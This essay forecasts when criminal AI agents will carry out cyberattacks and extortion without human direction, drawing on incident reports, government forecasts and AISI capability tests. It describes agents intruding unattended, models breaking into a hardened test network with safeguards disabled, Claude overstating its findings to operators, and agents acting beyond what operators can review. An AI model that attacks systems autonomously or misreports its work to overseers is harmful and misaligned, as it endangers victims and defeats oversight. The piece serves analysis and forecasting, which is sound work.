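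The figures could also greatly change how confident we should be. Suppose a company reported that nobody sent the agents an instruction for 30 of the 34 hours, and the victim's logs contained no sign of a person at work in that time. Hidden help would then be much less likely. If the chance of a misleading report fell from 40% to 10% as a result, the theft would justify a confidence of 0.72 instead of 0.39. But if the figures showed that a person had stepped in every twenty minutes, the theft would be hardly any evidence of long autonomous operation.

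## When will human direction stop limiting what criminal agents do?

Figures on unattended runs would also help to date a change that forecasters usually describe vaguely. A criminal may stop reading his agent's steps years before he trusts it with his money, so human direction is unlikely to end all at once. It is more useful to predict particular events, defined so that an investigator could check them:

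- **Most steps unattended.** Agents carry out most of a real campaign, and nobody reviews most of their actions beforehand.
- **Targets chosen by the agent.** The agent compares possible victims and attacks one that no person named or approved.
- **Unattended through to payment.** Nobody intervenes between the agent's launch and the moment the operator has money he can spend.
- **Operators who can't account for their agents.** An operator who wants to cooperate, and has his own records, can't say whom his agents attacked or what they did.

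Agents had done most of the steps in a real campaign when Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in September 2025. At least one ARTEX operator has since gone further.

No published criminal case clearly shows an agent choosing its own targets. Since 1988, worms have infected machines that nobody chose, so an agent counts as choosing its targets only if it compares victims. Agents that search widely for weak systems come close, but a person has usually decided what kind of victim to look for.

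No published case shows an AI agent carrying out extortion unattended through to payment. Agents will probably complete simpler crimes unattended first, such as emptying a cryptocurrency wallet, which, unlike extortion, doesn't require persuading someone to pay.

OpenAI, a lawful operator, has already come close to the last event. It took a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face with its own agents, although it had their transcripts. Confirming a criminal case would normally require an arrest and the operator's records, so such a case could occur years before anyone outside the operation knows.

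### How has the UK's 2025 forecast fared?

The best-known official forecast comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In May 2025, its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* said that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely "to 2027". People sometimes remember this as "before 2027", but it could also include 2027 itself, so in December 2026 the forecast has either a few weeks or about a year left. On the British government's standard scale, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%, so a single such attack wouldn't show that the forecast was unreasonable.

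The forecast has held so far for criminals and spies, judging by the public evidence. A person probably chose the neglected system that JADEPUFFER's agent attacked, and exploit_agent is known to have carried out only part of an attack without people.

But the NCSC also wrote, without attaching a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". That now looks wrong, because OpenAI's agents had nobody in the loop when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If an attack by a tester's agents counts, the event the NCSC thought unlikely happened within 14 months. The NCSC was writing about hostile attackers, so counting it isn't the most natural reading of the forecast. Still, a lack of capable AI systems can no longer explain the lack of such attacks by criminals.

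The NCSC's other main prediction, that AI would make existing techniques more effective rather than create new ones, has been more accurate. In November 2026 its annual review found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack, according to *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* by techUK, a trade association for technology companies. In December the NCSC advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which would include the NCSC's own analyses from that period.

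### What do newer forecasts predict?

Google's position changed within about ten weeks. In early September 2026, it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

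That report came with a two-stage forecast. OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* reports that Google expects agents to attack with almost no human intervention within one to three months, and fully autonomously within three to six. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* confirms the second stage and specifies that the attacks would be sophisticated. The often-repeated "one to three months" therefore refers to attacks that still involve humans slightly. Counting from publication, Google expects the first stage by mid-February 2027 and the second between then and mid-May.

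Those dates are close enough for the forecasts to be tested, but neither article gives a criterion for "fully autonomous". Without one, Google could end up judging its own forecast, because it sells security products and investigates many of these incidents.

Bitdefender, also a security vendor, expects more attacks in 2027 like the 3AM ransomware case, with a person choosing the objectives and an agent doing the repetitive work. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* reports that Dray Agha of Huntress, another vendor, has seen similar methods in several ransomware intrusions and expects a rapid increase. Bitdefender and Google could both be right, because directed attacks on valuable victims and unattended attacks on less valuable ones can grow at the same time.

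Other official warnings are harder to link to a specific event. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber capabilities: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement contained few details (Satter, 2026, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*). Europol, the EU's police agency, suggested in 2025 that fully autonomous AI could eventually lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI, but gave no date.

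In its 2026 review, the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to be used in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* calls this "likely", while The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* quotes "highly likely", which means a higher probability on the government's scale.

| Forecast | Prediction | Nearest event |
|---|---|---|
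| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks unlikely to 2027 | A whole intrusion unattended; payment not mentioned |
| Google, November 2026 | Almost no human involvement by mid-February 2027 | Most steps unattended, which has already happened |
| Google, November 2026 | Sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks by mid-May 2027 | A whole intrusion unattended, perhaps with targets chosen by the agent |
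| Bitdefender, 2026 | More attacks in 2027 with human objectives and AI execution | Most steps unattended, with people still choosing targets |
| Five Eyes, June 2026 | Cyber capabilities transformed within months | None, because it concerns capability |
| NCSC, November 2026 | AI-powered malware in an infrastructure attack by 2028 | None, because a person could still direct the malware |

None of these forecasts gives a date for the first crime that runs unattended through to payment, or for the first criminal who can't account for his agents. A forecasting platform could ask whether, by the end of 2028, a court document will describe an extortion payment that no person negotiated or approved. That would be easier to check than whether an attack was "autonomous".

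### How quickly are the agents improving?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, found that agents were still unreliable over long sequences of steps. Researchers track their progress using a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. The UK's AISI uses a rate of 80%, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed that often on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

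In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, a figure that appeared the next month in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

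Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, also finds that progress has accelerated. It worked with ten security professionals and used a 50% success rate to measure AI's offensive cyber capabilities. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found that these capabilities doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024.

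These trends are now hard to extend because AISI's tests are nearly too easy for the best models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results don't show how much longer a task would have to be before the model failed.

AISI therefore built harder tests, and in December 2026 it published results from one of them, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received only an objective. They formed theories about the defences, designed experiments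 to test those theories and built their own tools.

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4. (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* gives just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may be its fastest run.) These runs are better evidence of long autonomous work than the 34-hour theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, because AISI ran the test and knew that nobody was helping the models.

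But Zero Energy had only automated defences, with no person or AI system responding to the attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a network fault gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

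Criminals who rely on open-weight models will get this ability later. UK AISI found that these models trail the best closed ones on cyber tests by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. For example, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Haigh expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027. If the delay stays constant, the trend will reach these criminals later but continue at the same pace.

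### Why can a criminal accept a lower success rate?

A company might reasonably want an agent to succeed at least 80% of the time before giving it a job. A criminal can often accept much less, because a failed attack may cost him only some computing. Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, another of AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be:

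1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

An agent with a 30% success rate is slightly more likely to succeed at least once in five attempts than an agent with an 80% success rate is in one. Since models can complete longer tasks at lower success rates, a criminal who can retry may be able to use agents for tasks longer than the time horizon AISI publishes.

The attempts can also be cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If a criminal's agent cost the same per run and succeeded once in ten runs, the criminal would spend an average of $1,680 on computing per success, which is small compared with the ransoms in the GTG-2002 case.

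But real attempts often aren't independent. An agent that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries, and a failed attempt may lead the victim to fix the weakness. The criminal could move to another victim, unless he needs something only the first victim has.

Some steps also allow only one attempt. If an agent frightens a victim into calling the police, it can't start the negotiation again. Easy retries therefore help much more with finding and entering systems than with getting paid, so criminals have more reason to keep the payment stage under human direction.

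### When might an agent work alone for a month?

Suppose a criminal's agent can now do useful work for 8 hours without anyone reviewing it. We have assumed this figure because nobody has measured it. A run of 30 days, or 720 hours, would be 90 times as long and would leave time for a ransomware attack to go from break-in to payment. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(720 ÷ 8) = log₂ 90 ≈ 6.5

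Counting from December 2026, the three doubling times give these dates:

| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Time to reach 30 days | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 31 months | July 2029 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 37 months | January 2030 |
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 52 months | April 2031 |

The estimate also depends on the starting figure. If the 34-hour theft was one unattended run of skilled work, the agent would need only 4.4 more doublings, which would take about 21 months at the fastest rate.

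This calculation assumes that task length and running time grow together. AISI measures how long a task would take a person, but the 8 hours is the time an agent spends running, which can fall as agents get faster. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in about a third of the time that GPT-6 Astra needed. An agent that never runs unattended for more than two days might therefore complete a crime that would take a person a month. Human direction could then stop limiting what criminal agents do well before they run unattended for 30 days.

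The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the data, since 720 hours is 60 times the length of AISI's longest task. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises that test skills such as finding and exploiting security flaws. They don't test negotiating with a frightened manager or moving stolen money, and an agent could excel at the tested skills but fail at these.

Defenders will adapt too, and a longer run gives them more opportunities to notice the agent. If they have a 10% chance of detecting an intruder each day, an eight-hour intrusion will go unnoticed about 97% of the time, but a 30-day one only about 4%. To stay hidden as often on longer runs, the agent would have to become much harder to detect. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found little sign of this. Astra scored 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from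 51%. This is only one comparison of two models, but it suggests that the skills needed to stay hidden may improve more slowly than those needed to break in.

Better defences won't protect everyone equally. The NCSC's 2026 review warns of a widening gap between organisations that use AI to defend themselves and those with weak security. An agent that spends a day in each of 30 poorly defended small firms is also less likely to be detected in any one of them than an agent that spends a month in a bank. The trend could therefore stall for attacks on banks but continue for attacks on small firms.

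### Why might criminals keep directing their agents?

Even if an agent can run a crime alone, its operator may not want it to. The agents solved Zero Energy without help, but AISI points out that a person steering them might have improved their results. A criminal has reason to keep advising his agents as long as the advice is worth the time it takes.

Human advice is probably most useful when money changes hands. A ransomware gang has to judge whether a company that says it can't pay is bluffing. Laundering the money may require accounts in real people's names and accomplices who trust the gang. If a suspicious payment company freezes the money, the gang could lose everything the agent earned, so the gang has good reason to check this stage even if it ignores the rest.

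The choice of victim also affects the gang's safety. An agent might correctly calculate that a hospital is likely to pay because it needs to stay open, but miss how much police attention the attack would bring. Approving a short list of victims is simpler for the gang than anticipating every kind of victim, besides hospitals, that might cause the same trouble and telling the agent to avoid them all.

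People may also remain useful for avoiding detection. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced state attackers still have an advantage in sophisticated, long-running targeted operations. If he is right, espionage may need skilled people for longer than most crime will, because spies often want to stay in a particular network for months.

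These arguments are strongest for large ransoms and weaker for crimes that avoid the difficult stages. An operator could have his agent steal passwords and sell them in bulk to other criminals, who would then choose the victims and handle the extortion, leaving the agent only a simple sale to manage. With this kind of specialisation, agents could carry out a crime unattended through to payment long before they can manage a whole ransomware attack.

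### Can people approve what they don't understand?

Human direction could also continue as a formality that no longer limits what an agent does. Suppose a criminal with little technical training insists on approving every new system his agent enters. The agent asks to enter a server that it says holds backups for the company he is attacking. A hospital uses the same server. He would refuse if he knew this, but he can't interpret the evidence, so he approves the request.

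The more sophisticated an agent's work becomes, the harder it is to review. On Zero Energy, the models drew on cryptography and the internal workings of operating systems, which many criminals couldn't assess. There is also too much to read. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If only 1% of that were worth reading, a person would have about 550,000 words to get through. At 250 words a minute, that would take about 37 hours, more than twice as long as the run.

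The operator will probably read a summary that the agent wrote. Claude overstated its findings in GTG-1002, and the operators there were skilled enough to check them. A less skilled operator may be unable to tell whether a summary is true. He could ask a second model to review the work, but he would then be relying on that model's judgement instead of his own.

Suppose that in one month an agent tries to take 100 actions that its operator would stop if he understood them. It asks his permission for 60. He understands 10 of those requests well enough to refuse, and he approves the other 50. The agent takes the remaining 40 without his knowledge. An investigator reading the log would find 60 decisions by a person and might conclude that he supervised the agent closely, but he stopped only 10% of the actions he would have objected to.

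Investigators could assess whether an operator scrutinized an agent's requests by counting how many the operator rejected and checking whether the operator ever asked for more evidence. Researchers could also test this directly by giving people of varying skill an agent's requests from a simulated attack, including some that would hit the wrong victim, and counting how many of those they catch.

Human approval could become a formality much earlier than the dates in the extrapolation, because this doesn't depend on agents running for 30 days. It begins when operators don't understand the work they are approving, which happens sooner for novices than for experts. Novices who use ARTEX may never have been able to judge their agents' technical choices, though they can still decide whom to attack and when to stop. Skilled gangs will probably keep real control over technical decisions for longer,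 especially when a large ransom depends on those decisions.
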